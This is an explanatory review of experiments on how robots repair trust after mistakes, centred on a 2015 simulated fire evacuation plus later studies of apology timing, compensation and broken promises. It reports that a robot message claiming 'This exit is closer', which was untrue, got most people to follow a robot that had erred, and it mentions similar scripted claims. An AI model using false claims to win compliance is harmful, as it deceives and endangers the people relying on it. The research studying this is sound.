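# Paul Robinette's work on timing and methods of robot trust repair

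## How the researchers defined, measured and broke trust in a robot

Trust repair is anything a person or machine says or does to restore trust after letting someone down. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, the roboticists Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and Ayanna Howard studied what a robot should say after a mistake and when it should say it. They wanted robots to lead people out of burning buildings, which works only if people follow them. From a simulated office evacuation in 2015, they concluded that a robot should hold its apology or promise until the person is deciding whether to follow it again.

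Robinette, Wagner and Howard noted in their 2013 paper *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency* that firefighters need time to arrive, and that some fires are too fierce to enter by then. A robot already in the building to clean floors or serve food could switch to guiding people when the alarm sounds. Most of those people would never have used it as a guide before, so one bad experience could be all they knew about it.

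### A definition built on risk

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, define trust as the belief of one agent (the trustor) that another (the trustee, here the robot) will act to reduce a risk the trustor has taken by depending on it. They drew on earlier definitions that treated trust as a willingness or an attitude, but preferred "belief" because the word already has a use in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. There, a belief is used to estimate how likely the other side is to act in a given way. This matters for repair because new information can change that estimate.

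Their standard illustration is the trust fall, a game in which one person, the trustor, leans back and another is supposed to catch them. Leaning back is the trusting action, and staying upright is the no-trust action. The catcher either keeps trust or violates it. For the situation to call for trust, the catcher's behavior must matter to the trustor only if the trustor leans back. Having trust kept must be best for the trustor, not trusting second best, and having trust violated worst. If staying upright were best, nobody would have a reason to lean back. The trustor must also think the catcher is likely enough to catch them.

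The team tested whether other people agreed on which situations call for trust by giving 128 online participants short stories about investing, hiring and finding a way through a building. Participants agreed 93% of the time that the stories meeting these conditions called for trust, but only 66% of the time that the other stories did not. Wagner and colleagues found that the less a story resembled ordinary social life, the more people invented reasons for deciding whether it called for trust.

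Risk, in this scheme, is the size of the possible loss multiplied by the probability that the trustee fails:

R = L × p

The loss L is the difference between the outcome when trust is kept and the outcome when it is violated, so it is larger when falling over broken glass than over soft grass. The probability p depends on what the trustor believes about the trustee, and rises if the catcher looks weak or is not paying attention. The trustor then compares R with a personal threshold for acceptable risk of this kind, which might be low for someone with a bad back or someone a partner recently dropped.

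The 2013 paper supplies numbers for a fire. They are idealized, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Robot leads to an exit | Robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the robot | 0 | −20 |
| Person ignores the robot | −5 | −5 |

The −5 is the loss from searching for an exit alone, which is the same whatever the robot does. The loss at stake in following the robot is 20. Suppose a person who has just met the robot estimates its chance of failure at 0.1. The risk of following is then 20 × 0.1 = 2, which is less than 5, so following is the better choice. If the robot then leads the person on a pointless detour and the estimate rises to 0.4, the risk becomes 8 and searching alone is better. The detour is a trust violation, which is an act or failure by the trustee that lowers the trustor's trust.

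A repair message could work by lowering p, the person's estimate. If "I promise to be a better guide" brings p down from 0.4 to 0.2, the risk falls to 4 and following the robot is again the better choice. The message only has to bring p below 0.25, where 20 × p equals 5, not back to the original 0.1. Someone at 0.26 therefore needs very little persuading, while someone at 0.9 may lower their estimate a good deal after the same promise and still not follow the robot.

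The message changes the person's estimate of how likely the robot is to fail, but not the actual likelihood. If the detour was a fluke and the robot fails one time in twenty, the promise corrects excessive caution, but if the robot fails four times in ten, the promise leads the person to take a bad risk. Calibrated trust matches what the robot can do. Robinette's current research aims for this. AI-CARING's *Paul Robinette*, a profile from a research institute that works on smart assistants, describes the aim as aligning people's use of the assistants with the assistants' actual capabilities. Overtrust is relying on a robot more than its abilities or record justify. In the model, an overtrusting person has underestimated the risk.

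The team considered overtrust from early on. One participant in a pilot simulation judged a robot more trustworthy because it seemed faster. In a later survey on robotic exoskeletons for children with impaired mobility, most parents expected their children to run, jump or climb in the device. The children were under nine years old on average, yet 62% of parents would typically or completely trust their child to handle a risky situation. Wagner and colleagues concluded that a social robot should be able to recognize when someone trusts it too much and discourage them from taking the risk.

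### Breaking trust in a maze

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, their 2015 paper on apologies and promises, Robinette, Howard and Wagner wrote that "to repair trust one must know how to break trust." They learned how to break it from two online experiments, which they reported in full in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017). Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, used the arrow keys to move through a simulated building and look for the one exit. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. The second round used a new maze, but the robot performed just as it had in the first.

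An efficient robot went straight to the exit and could reach it within 30 seconds. A circuitous robot took many wrong turns and needed about 90 seconds. An incorrect robot drove without hesitation to a corner with no exit and stopped there. The team had piloted other failures, such as circling an obstacle or repeatedly bumping into a wall, but dropped them because participants took too long to notice that anything was wrong. Some spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that never stopped searching.

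The two experiments differed in what participants stood to lose. In the first, which 106 people completed, a $1 bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. The instructions showed that people with a good robot typically earned about $1, people without a robot about $0.50 and people with a bad robot about nothing, the order of outcomes the definition requires. In the second, with 129 people, a simulated emergency replaced the bonus. A countdown ran in the middle of the screen, and participants "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds.

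The researchers measured trust by whether a participant chose the robot and whether they later agreed that they had trusted it when making that choice. Both measures were yes or no because, the researchers argued, nobody can half lean back in a trust fall, and people who answer on a graded scale drift toward its middle. The table shows the percentage-point change from the first round to the second among participants who had chosen the robot in the first.

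| Guidance in round 1 | Bonus: chose the robot | Bonus: reported trust | Emergency: chose the robot | Emergency: reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | −17 | −4 | −3 | +3 |
| Circuitous or incorrect | −30 | −53 | −50 | −53 |

One poor performance cut reported trust by 53 points in both experiments. The loss of trust did not differ significantly between a robot that took a long detour and one that never reached the exit. This result was convenient for later work, because a robot that takes a detour still brings the participant to the next stage of an experiment.

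Under the bonus, though, participants' choices did not match the trust they reported. After poor guidance 70% chose the robot again, against 83% after good guidance, a difference that was not statistically significant. Twenty of the 60 people with a bad robot chose it again but would not say they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues later attributed the choice to a belief that a poor guide was better than none, but the tally of written comments in the 2017 paper points more to curiosity, which 12 of the 20 mentioned. Most of those who praised the robot as better than going alone had also said they trusted it. Asked what motivated them, 55 participants ranked money first, 25 time and 24 fun. A dollar is a small loss, and many people cared more about seeing what the robot would do next, so choosing the robot was a poor sign of trust.

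This is why the team turned to emergencies. In a simulated emergency with survival at stake, half of the people whom a robot had guided badly refused to use it in the second round. The correlation between reporting trust and choosing the robot in that round was 0.745, compared with 0.422 in the bonus experiment, where 1 would mean that the two yes-or-no answers matched perfectly. People were also warier from the start. About 70% used the robot in the first round, compared with 85% in the bonus experiment, and many explained that they were unwilling to let a machine decide whether they lived.

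The comparison between money and survival doesn't isolate the effect of the threat, because the emergency robot also had waving arms and signs marking it as an evacuation robot, and the time limits differed. The 0.745 also calls for some caution, because participants reported their trust after the round, and Wagner and colleagues suspected that people in some of their experiments said they had trusted a robot because they had followed it. Robinette and colleagues also acknowledged that participants were somewhere safe, probably at home, without the adrenaline of a real fire. Still, the emergency gave the researchers a mistake that reliably broke trust and a choice that largely agreed with the trust people reported. In their repair experiment, they could therefore measure trust by the following rate, the share of participants who follow the robot in the emergency.

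### Repair between people

The team drew on research about people for ideas about what the robot might say. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 participants play a repeated money game. In each round the participant held $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled it to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner was a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. Before those first two rounds, half of the participants also received notes falsely promising to return $12. Just before the third decision, participants received a handwritten note containing a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both or neither.

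Among people who had not been lied to, a promise raised the probability of passing money in round 3 by 0.58. The effect fell to 0.35 in round 4 and 0.15 in round 5, and was no longer significant by round 6, because people could see that partners who had promised nothing were also returning $9. The promise sped up a recovery that good behavior would have produced anyway. After a lie, a promise had almost no effect in round 3, and Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that deception with no later message lowered the long-run probability of passing by 0.37.

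The apology alone had no significant effect at any stage. It expressed regret and self-blame ("I really screwed up") but offered no explanation or compensation, and the researchers thought a fuller apology might have worked.

In *When More Blame is Better than Less*, Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006) compared apologies that accepted the blame (an internal attribution) with apologies that pointed to outside causes, such as pressure from a boss (an external attribution). They asked 189 college students to play a manager deciding whether to hire an accountant who had misfiled a tax return in a previous job and apologized in one of these two ways. The error was a matter of competence in some versions and integrity in others. Accepting the blame repaired trust better after a failure of competence, while blaming outside causes worked better after a breach of integrity.

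From this work, Robinette and colleagues hypothesized that a robot can repair trust by apologizing or by promising to do better. The support for promises was much stronger. Schweitzer's apology had failed, and all four of Kim's versions contained an apology, so Kim's comparison could show which kind of apology works better but not whether either works better than saying nothing. Kim's results also suggest that the type of violation matters, and Schweitzer's did not closely match a robot's. A robot that gets lost has committed a performance violation, a failure of ability. The 2015 paper describes Schweitzer's partner as making "apparently honest mistakes" when it did not lie, but a partner who keeps all $18 has committed something closer to a moral violation, a breach of fairness or good faith.

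The money game also left the question of timing open. Its notes arrived between the bad news of round 2 and the decision of round 3, so each was both a response to the violation and an appeal before the next choice. With a robot guide, more time can pass between the violation and the next choice. The robot may get lost on the way to a meeting and have no reason to ask for anyone's trust again until the fire alarm sounds.

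## The 2015 experiment on apologies, promises and information

In their 2015 experiment, Robinette and colleagues left a delay between a robot's mistake and the participant's next decision about whether to follow it. The robot led each participant to a meeting room, in most cases badly, and later offered to lead the same person out of a fire. It could address its mistake on arrival at the room or when the person was choosing an exit.

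### The office and the alarm

The online simulation showed an office building with a main entrance, several rooms and four emergency exits, only two of which had exit signs. Wagner and colleagues later described the simulation as a more realistic version of the maze. The robot was a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled research robot. It had two arms for pointing and signs that identified it as an emergency guide. Participants again came from Mechanical Turk and earned $2 each.

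Participants practiced moving around, then started at the main entrance with instructions to follow the robot to a meeting room. They had no advance information about how well it would guide them. The robot stopped at a series of points along the way, pointed to the next one with its arms, and moved on when the participant came close. As in the maze, it took either an efficient or a circuitous route. The circuitous route went into another room and around it. On arrival, the robot thanked the participant, who then answered yes or no to whether it had done a good job and explained the answer in a text box.

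The next screen announced a fire alarm and warned participants that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. They could take any route without affecting their pay. They had 30 seconds, shown on a countdown to a tenth of a second. The robot directed them to the nearest unmarked exit. A clearly visible sign pointed to a different exit about the same distance away, and participants could also go back the way they had come in.

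People who distrusted the robot could leave by a nearby marked exit and lose almost nothing, whereas in the maze people without the robot had to search. Of the 149 people who did not follow the robot, 126 left by the nearby marked exit, 11 retraced their steps to the main entrance, 7 found another marked exit farther away, and only 5 failed to get out.

### Eight versions

Each participant saw one of eight versions. In one, the robot guided the participant efficiently and displayed no message. In the other seven, it took the detour, and the only differences were what appeared in a speech bubble above the robot and when. An early repair message appeared on arrival at the meeting room, before the question about the robot's performance. A late one appeared during the emergency, as the participant decided whether to follow the robot.

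| Version | Guidance | Message | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient control | Efficient | None | |
| Circuitous control | Circuitous | None | |
| Blank bubble | Circuitous | Speech bubble with no text | Emergency |
| Early promise | Circuitous | "I promise to be a better guide next time." | Arrival |
| Early apology | Circuitous | "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | Arrival |
| Late promise | Circuitous | "I promise to be a better guide this time." | Emergency |
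| Late apology | Circuitous | "I'm very sorry it took so long to get to the meeting room." | Emergency |
| Information | Circuitous | "This exit is closer." | Emergency |

The researchers developed these versions in stages. Drawing on the research on people, they first hypothesized that a robot can repair trust with apologies and promises, even when it offers no evidence that it will improve. They initially tried these only on arrival, and neither worked. They then hypothesized that a robot can repair trust by giving people information relevant to their decision. "This exit is closer" makes sense only when someone is choosing an exit, so the robot gave this information during the emergency, and it worked.

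They then moved the apology and the promise to the emergency as well. Their third hypothesis was that this would have no effect, because they had already established that participants understood and remembered the early messages.

The researchers did not expect the timing result, which counts in its favor. But the order of events suggests that they recruited the groups one after another instead of randomly assigning people to all eight versions at once. If so, the early and late groups could have differed in more than the message they saw.

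### Who followed the robot

The researchers recruited 480 people and excluded 30 who had taken similar surveys, entered more than one version of the experiment or left too much of the survey blank. Of the remaining 450, 29% failed the manipulation check, which tested whether participants had noticed and remembered the robot's message. Participants chose from nine descriptions of the message, including repair messages that the robot had not used and absurd options such as "The robot recited poetry." Excluding those who chose wrongly left 319 people, with an average age of 31.7. About 38% were women, and all but six reported being from the United States.

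The detour broke trust, as the researchers intended. Of the people whose robot took an efficient route, 98% thought it had guided them to the room well, 71% followed it in the fire and 66% reported trusting it during the fire. When the robot took a detour and gave no message, the figures were 36%, 24% and 21%.

All three late messages raised the following rate significantly above that 24%. The two early messages and the blank bubble did not. Robinette and colleagues concluded that apologies and promises can repair trust and that, contrary to their third hypothesis, timing is critical.

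The table below gives the result for each version, with counts reconstructed from the published statistics. Each test's published result includes the combined size of the two groups, so subtracting the 58 people in the circuitous control gives the size of the other group. For example, the test of the early promise covered 83 people, so 25 had received that promise. The reported p-values and the total of 170 followers then determine how many people in each group followed the robot. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the message had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

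| Version | Followed the robot | Rate | Reported p-value against circuitous control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient control | 40 of 56 | 71% | below 0.001 |
| Circuitous control | 14 of 58 | 24% | |
| Blank bubble | 15 of 38 | 39% | 0.110 |
| Early promise | 10 of 25 | 40% | 0.144 |
| Early apology | 14 of 34 | 41% | 0.086 |
| Late promise | 26 of 33 | 79% | below 0.001 |
| Late apology | 21 of 34 | 62% | below 0.001 |
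| Information | 30 of 41 | 73% | below 0.001 |

The chi-square statistics printed beside these p-values must be wrong. Chi-square measures how far the groups differ. The printed value for the early promise is 0.033, which would mean almost no difference, but the counts give 2.14. The p-values do match the counts, and the conclusions are based on the p-values.

### How strong the timing effect is

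Nayyar and Wagner (2018), who tried to replicate the result in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, summarized it as 40% of people following the robot after an early apology or promise and 79% after a late one. Those figures match the promise groups alone. With the apology groups included, 24 of 59 people (41%) followed the robot after an early message and 47 of 67 (70%) after a late one. The gap is still large, with a p-value of about 0.001 in a test the researchers did not report.

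When the researchers tested the messages separately, timing had a significant effect for the promise (p = 0.003) but not for the apology (p = 0.089). The gaps were 39 and 21 percentage points respectively, figures that also appear in Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. Robinette and colleagues suggested that a promise shows a definite intention to do better, whereas an apology shows only that the robot has recognized its error. The experiment is too small to establish this explanation, though it may be right, because the 18-point difference between the gaps could easily arise by chance in groups of this size (p is about 0.28 on the reconstructed counts).

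The evidence that early repair did not work is weaker than the evidence that late repair worked better. Both early groups followed the robot more often than the circuitous control did, by 16 and 17 percentage points. Combined, they followed it 41% of the time, against 24% for the control, which is just short of significance (p of about 0.056). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly no gain to a gain of 33 points. If 15 people instead of 14 had followed the robot after the early apology, the effect of that message would have been significant on its own (p = 0.046). It is therefore too strong to conclude that early repair had no effect, since the early groups had only 25 and 34 people and the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

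However, 39% of the people who saw the blank bubble, which contained no apology or promise, followed the robot, almost exactly the rate after an early message. Whatever raised that group's rate above 24% might also have raised the early groups' rates, even if the messages had no effect.

The manipulation check is one possible explanation. The two control groups had no message to remember, and their sizes suggest that few if any of their members failed the check. If none did, all 131 people who failed came from the six groups that saw a speech bubble, and those groups lost 39% of their members. If those six groups also started out equal in size, with about 56 people each, the early-promise group lost more than half. The experiment would then compare people who read and remembered the robot's message with a control group that includes inattentive people. Attentive people may be more willing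 to follow a robot whatever its message.

The check also came after the decision, which could inflate the following rates for late messages in particular. A participant who turned toward the exit sign had less time to read a bubble above the robot than one who followed it, and so was probably more likely to fail the check and be excluded from the results. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole timing effect. If everyone missing from the two promise groups had followed the robot at the control's rate of 24%, the late rate would fall from 79% to about 56% and the early rate from 40% to about 31%, which leaves a gap of 25 points.

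The group with the blank bubble seems to have gone through the same filter as the late-message groups, so it is a fairer baseline for them than the circuitous control. The late promise (p < 0.001) and the information about the exit (p ≈ 0.003) both did significantly better than the blank bubble. The late apology also did better, at 62% against 39%, but the difference was not quite significant (p ≈ 0.059). The researchers inferred from the blank bubble that the content of a message matters, not just the attention it attracts. Their data support this well for the promise and the information, but only tentatively for the apology.

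Another problem is that the late promise said "this time" instead of "next time", although the researchers described the late messages as the same apologies and promises. A participant in a meeting room might reasonably take "next time" to mean the next walk to a meeting, not a fire. The apology's wording hardly changed, and the gap between its early and late results was about half as large as the promise's. This may be chance, given the calculation above, but part of the promise's advantage could come from clearer wording rather than better timing. Showing the "next time" promise to another group during the emergency would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the experiment had no such group.

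### Why a late message might work

The result surprised the researchers because only one survey question and a short paragraph about the fire separated the two moments. They thought it unlikely that participants had forgotten the early message, since they had verified at the end that participants understood it. But they had removed the people who could not identify it. Forgetting is a plausible explanation for those people, who may have been the majority in the early-promise group.

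They conjectured that a promise has more effect when people are certain it will apply. In the meeting room, the robot's promise concerns an occasion that may never come, so people may give it little weight, whereas after the alarm it concerns a decision that is definitely happening. They also thought the same may be true for apologies, but the idea fits apologies less well, because an apology for a slow trip is about the past, which is equally certain at both moments.

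The survey question may partly explain why early messages worked less well than late ones. It came between the early message and the alarm, and asked participants to judge the robot's guidance and give their reasons. Participants who had just read a promise to do better therefore had to think about the detour again, and most wrote a complaint about it. A late message appeared after the survey, immediately before the decision. If this explanation is right, an early promise might work better in ordinary life, where people aren't usually surveyed right after a robot's mistake.

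Robinette and colleagues advised that a robot wait to attempt trust repair until a person next decides whether to trust it. The results support giving a message at that point, but they offer less reason to stay silent until then, because the early messages did no visible harm and no group received messages at both times. A robot that apologized on arrival and made its promise after the alarm might do at least as well as one that waited.

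*When Robots Say No* (2025) cites the finding in support of giving an explanation during the violation, but the 2015 experiment did not test that timing. Testing it would have required a message while the robot was still leading the participant around the wrong room. The messages that worked came after the detour, when the participant faced a new decision.

### A reason to follow that was not true

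After reading "This exit is closer", 73% of people followed a robot that had led them on a detour, compared with 71% who followed a robot that had made no mistake. The claim was untrue, since the robot's exit and the marked exit were about the same distance from the meeting room. The researchers acknowledged that the information was "not necessarily correct". Participants did not try to confirm it, and could hardly have done so in the 30 seconds they had.

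The message explained why the robot was now pointing away from a visible exit sign, which looked illogical. Participants generally accepted this explanation, although the message also left the detour unexplained. The researchers took this as support for the view that a robot must give relevant information for people to overlook an earlier error.

It is doubtful that this counts as trust repair by the team's definition, because the message need not change what a person believes about the robot. A claim about the exits can work by making the alternative look worse. In the team's idealized fire, a person who put the risk of following at 8 after a detour would leave the robot, because the risk of searching alone was only 5. If a message convinces them that the risk of going alone is 10, they will follow the robot even if they think it just as likely to fail as before, though they must trust its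 honesty or its map enough to believe what it says about the exits.

Reported trust could have helped settle this. The researchers asked every participant about their trust in the final survey, but for the groups that saw messages, they analyzed only whether participants followed the robot. They justified this by citing the high correlation between the two measures in the emergency maze. No robot in the maze had apologized, made a promise or argued for its route, so the correlation may not hold for people who had just read such a message.

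The team also tried more elaborate messages. Wagner lists three that are not among the eight versions above. In one, the robot apologized for the slow trip, took the blame, and said it had had trouble seeing the room but had fixed its camera. In another, it apologized, blamed its programmers for giving it the wrong map, and said it now had the right one. The third was "The other exit is blocked." Wagner gives a total of 844 participants for the trust repair conditions.

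The two apologies that assign blame adapt the comparison by Kim, Dirks and colleagues, whose results would favor the robot that blames its own camera. But both apologies also say that someone has fixed the fault, which is a reason to expect better guidance whoever was to blame. Comparing either one with a plain apology, which mentions no fix, therefore cannot separate the effect of assigning blame from the effect of announcing a fix. "The other exit is blocked" gives people a stronger reason to follow the robot than "This exit is closer" does, because anyone who believes it has one fewer way out and may follow the robot for that reason alone.

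## Later experiments on when and how a robot should repair trust

The 2015 experiment could not show why people responded to an apology or promise made during the fire but responded much less, if at all, to one made on arrival at the meeting room. Nayyar and Wagner investigated why with 558 new participants from Mechanical Turk. They kept the detour, the meeting room and the alarm, and varied when the message appeared, how long a late message stayed on the screen, the length of the survey between the mistake and the decision, and whether there was an emergency.

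They discarded 35 submissions as invalid and another 234 because participants failed the manipulation check. Those 234 were 45% of the valid submissions, compared with 29% in 2015. The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages and test statistics.

| Version | Followed the robot | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early message | 7 of 31 | 22.6% |
| Late message | 23 of 33 | 69.7% |
| Late message, shown for 5 seconds | 21 of 31 | 67.7% |
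| Late message, shown for 3 seconds | 16 of 30 | 53.3% |
| Early message, short survey | 13 of 39 | 33.3% |
| Late message, short survey | 21 of 36 | 58.3% |
| Early message, no emergency | 15 of 36 | 41.7% |
| Late message, no emergency | 25 of 50 | 50.0% |

The first two rows repeat the 2015 comparison, and the gap of 47 percentage points is highly significant (p < 0.001). Excluding the many people who failed the manipulation check probably inflates the gap. Nayyar and Wagner aimed for 60 people per group, so the late group may have lost nearly half of its members. If the excluded people had followed the robot at 24%, the 2015 rate for people who got no message, the late rate would drop to about 49% and the early rate would stay near 23%, so timing would still make a difference of about 26 points.

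Every group in 2018 received a message, so the experiment cannot show whether an early message is better than none. But 22.6% of participants followed the robot after an early message, which is close to that 24% and well below the 41% who did so in 2015. The 2015 data left open the possibility that early repair has a modest benefit. That now looks less likely, although comparing groups across two experiments is risky.

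### Attention, memory and urgency

Nayyar and Wagner reasoned that if a message can influence people who haven't taken it in, showing it more briefly should make no difference. The share of participants who followed the robot fell from 69.7% when the message stayed up to 53.3% when it vanished after three seconds, and they concluded that people need to read and internalize it. The evidence for this is weak. They compared the timed messages only with the early message, and even the three-second version did better than that (p = 0.013). On the reconstructed counts, neither the drop from an unlimited display to three seconds (p ≈ 0.18) nor the drop from five seconds to three (p ≈ 0.25) is significant. A worse problem is that the manipulation check removed everyone who could not identify the message, since their choices would have shown whether an unread message works.

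To test the role of memory, Nayyar and Wagner cut the survey in the meeting room down to its yes-or-no question about the robot's performance. Participants no longer had to write out their reasons, so they reached the decision sooner. The share who followed the robot rose by 11 points after an early message (p = 0.32) and fell by 11 points after a late one (p = 0.33). Nayyar and Wagner suggested that people forget the early apology over time, which makes them less likely to follow the robot, but also forget the detour, which makes them more likely to follow it. Both changes fit this explanation but could easily be due to chance.

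Early messages may have failed in 2015 partly because participants had to write a complaint straight after reading them, but the short survey suggests this was not the whole reason. Without the writing task, the late message still led the early one by 25 points, a significant difference on the reconstructed counts (p ≈ 0.03).

Removing the emergency made the biggest difference. In these versions a screen asked participants to leave the building, and no countdown appeared, though a timer still ran in the background. Half of the participants followed the robot after a late message and 41.7% after an early one, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.44). The advantage of late repair shrank from 47 percentage points to 8. This drop is significant on the reconstructed counts (p ≈ 0.01) and is the best supported of the three new results.

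Nayyar and Wagner had expected something like this. They cited evidence that people under time pressure attend to fewer cues and rely heavily on the ones they notice, and a speech bubble above a robot at the point of decision is hard to miss. They also described choices without an emergency as apparently random. That is doubtful, because participants had three ways to go, so random choices would have put the share who followed the robot nearer a third than a half.

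The advice to delay an apology until the next decision therefore rests on evidence from emergencies with a time limit. The experiment cannot show whether the danger or the time limit matters more, because it removed both together. Waiting may still help in calmer settings, since the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from about −13 to +30. But the result gives designers of office robots little reason to delay an apology.

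### Explaining a refusal as it happens

*When Robots Say No* tested a message sent during the violation. Its 38 participants played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was evacuating someone the player could not see. It told half of the players only "I'm busy" and the other half that it had to help someone out of the building first. The robot became available again after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

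At nine points in the game, players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10. The explanation for the refusal made little difference at first, as trust fell from 7.95 to 4.74 with it and from 8.11 to 4.26 without it. By the end of the game, trust had returned to 7.89 among players who got the explanation but only to 6.21 among the others (p = 0.026). The researchers suggested that people first react emotionally to a refusal and then weigh the reason for it.

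A longer trust questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gives weaker support. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.047 versus p = 0.090), but the two drops are too similar in size to be evidence that the explanation made a difference.

The game's results neither confirm nor contradict the timing rule, because no group received the explanation later and players only rated their trust. They never had to choose whether to depend on the robot, because they needed it for the shared fires anyway. The results do suggest that a message can have a delayed benefit when the robot's later behavior supports it. In the simulated evacuation, participants saw no good behavior from the robot between the early apology and the alarm.

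A refusal also differs from getting lost because it is deliberate. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), participants followed a human or robot partner through a simulated military mission and ran into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining an error repaired participants' views of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a choice repaired only their view of its ability. In the firefighting game, by contrast, ratings of the robot's integrity rose among players who got the explanation. The reasons given may account for the difference, since the firefighting robot had left to rescue somebody, whereas the military partner had put the mission ahead of the participant's safety.

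### Apologizing, explaining or offering to make up for it

Robinette returned to the content of repair messages with Timea Nagy, Maartje de Graaf and others in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025). They compared an apology, a denial, an explanation, an offer of compensation and silence after either a performance violation or a moral one, and found compensation the most effective. Nagy's master's thesis, *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (2023), gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment, though the published figures may differ.

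The task adapted a search game from Robinette's group. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) describes an earlier version of the game. In that version, the team lost 100 points whether the violation was of moral trust or performance trust, but the robot gained those points for itself only in the moral violation.

In Nagy's version, participants spent seven 30-second rounds collecting coins in a maze while a robot called Pepper searched elsewhere. After each round, the participant and the robot decided, without seeing each other's choice, whether to put their coins into a team score or keep them. If both shared, the team score grew by more than they could earn separately. If only one shared, that player got nothing for the round. Pepper cooperated for three rounds and then let the participant down in each of the remaining four. In the performance violation,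 it shared but had found no coins, and in the moral violation, it found coins and kept them. It displayed a message after each failure, except in the silent groups.

Nagy recruited 268 people and kept 217, in ten groups of 14 to 28. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the robot's performance averaged 4.15 after offers of compensation, significantly higher than the 3.34 after apologies and 3.26 after explanations. Willingness to work with the robot again was also higher after compensation (3.95) than after an apology (2.60). Setting aside variation due to the type of violation, the choice of message accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance trust and 6% in willingness (partial eta squared).

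The thesis says in its discussion that compensation did better than every other strategy, but its tests do not show that compensation beat silence. Performance trust in the silent groups averaged about 3.96, close to the figure for compensation. People also rated an apologizing robot as less honest (2.77) than one that said nothing (3.99). By the last round, the apologizing robot had repeatedly apologized for something it kept doing, so silence may have seemed less insincere.

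The robot's "compensation" also consisted only of promises. In one message it promised to do better and "find extra coins for the team," and in the others it promised to hand over some of its points. Nagy notes that the robot acted the same way whatever it said, so the experiment tested offers of compensation that participants never saw it honor. The explanations had problems too. After a moral violation, one explanation was that the robot had found a lot of coins and "wanted to keep them for myself," which is unlikely to restore trust.

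The type of violation affected moral trust (trust in the robot's honesty and good faith) more than the message did, accounting for about 24% of the variation compared with 4%. Participants' decisions about their coins showed the same pattern. Among those whose robot stayed silent, 61% of participants with a selfish robot kept their coins by the last round, compared with 22% of those whose robot had found no coins.

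The message had no detectable effect on these decisions (p = 0.93), but the test was weak. It used one percentage per group per round, and its published degrees of freedom imply that it included all seven rounds, even the four in which participants chose before seeing any repair message.

*Would You Trust Me Now*, a related lab study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, supports at least one practical conclusion, that robots should avoid denials. After both kinds of violation, people were more uncomfortable when the robot denied the fault than when it apologized or offered compensation.

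None of these studies varied the timing of the message, but Nagy cites earlier research by de Graaf and Baptist Liefooghe as showing that apologies work better soon after a violation, which is the opposite of the 2015 advice.

### When the robot fails again

A promise was the most successful late message in the 2015 experiment, but the experiment ended with the evacuation, so participants never had to react to a broken promise. In *Robot Broken Promise*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) showed online participants a robot that failed repeatedly, with its words and gestures giving conflicting information. When the robot promised to improve and then failed again, trust fell significantly further than when it had offered only a general apology. A promise therefore suits a robot that has fixed the fault or will not be needed again. If the robot is likely to repeat the mistake, a promise restores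 trust at first but leads to a larger loss later.

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues tracked trust through a longer series of failures. Each participant made 60 simulated hospital deliveries, choosing each time whether to send a robot on its own or steer it. Robots sent alone succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

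The researchers treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and used 16 people's choices to estimate how likely it was to change after each event.

| What happened | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0.00 |
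| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0.00 |

The messages that best protected high trust did nothing to restore low trust. Of the messages, long explanations restored low trust most often, but a single successful delivery was twice as likely to restore it. In the long explanations, the robot also said that someone had fixed the fault or was fixing it, so they may have worked better because of that news rather than the extra detail. The estimates are rough because 960 deliveries with a failure rate of one in four would give at most about 60 failures for each kind of message, and people steered some deliveries themselves, which lowered the number further. The study also had no silent robot for comparison.

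Judged by points alone, people in the high-trust state trusted the robot too much. Participants earned 50 points when a robot succeeded alone, lost 100 when it failed and earned 30 for steering. At a 75% success rate, sending the robot earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half of what steering earned. A robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering. Yet people in the high-trust state sent it on every simple delivery and on 91% of complex ones. A message that restored high trust therefore moved people toward the choice that earned fewer points.

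### A small average and a large effect

*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan. The meta-analysis pooled the results of 22 experiments (3,763 participants) that compared some form of repair with no repair. Repair had a statistically significant effect, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful." Apologies and explanations worked best.

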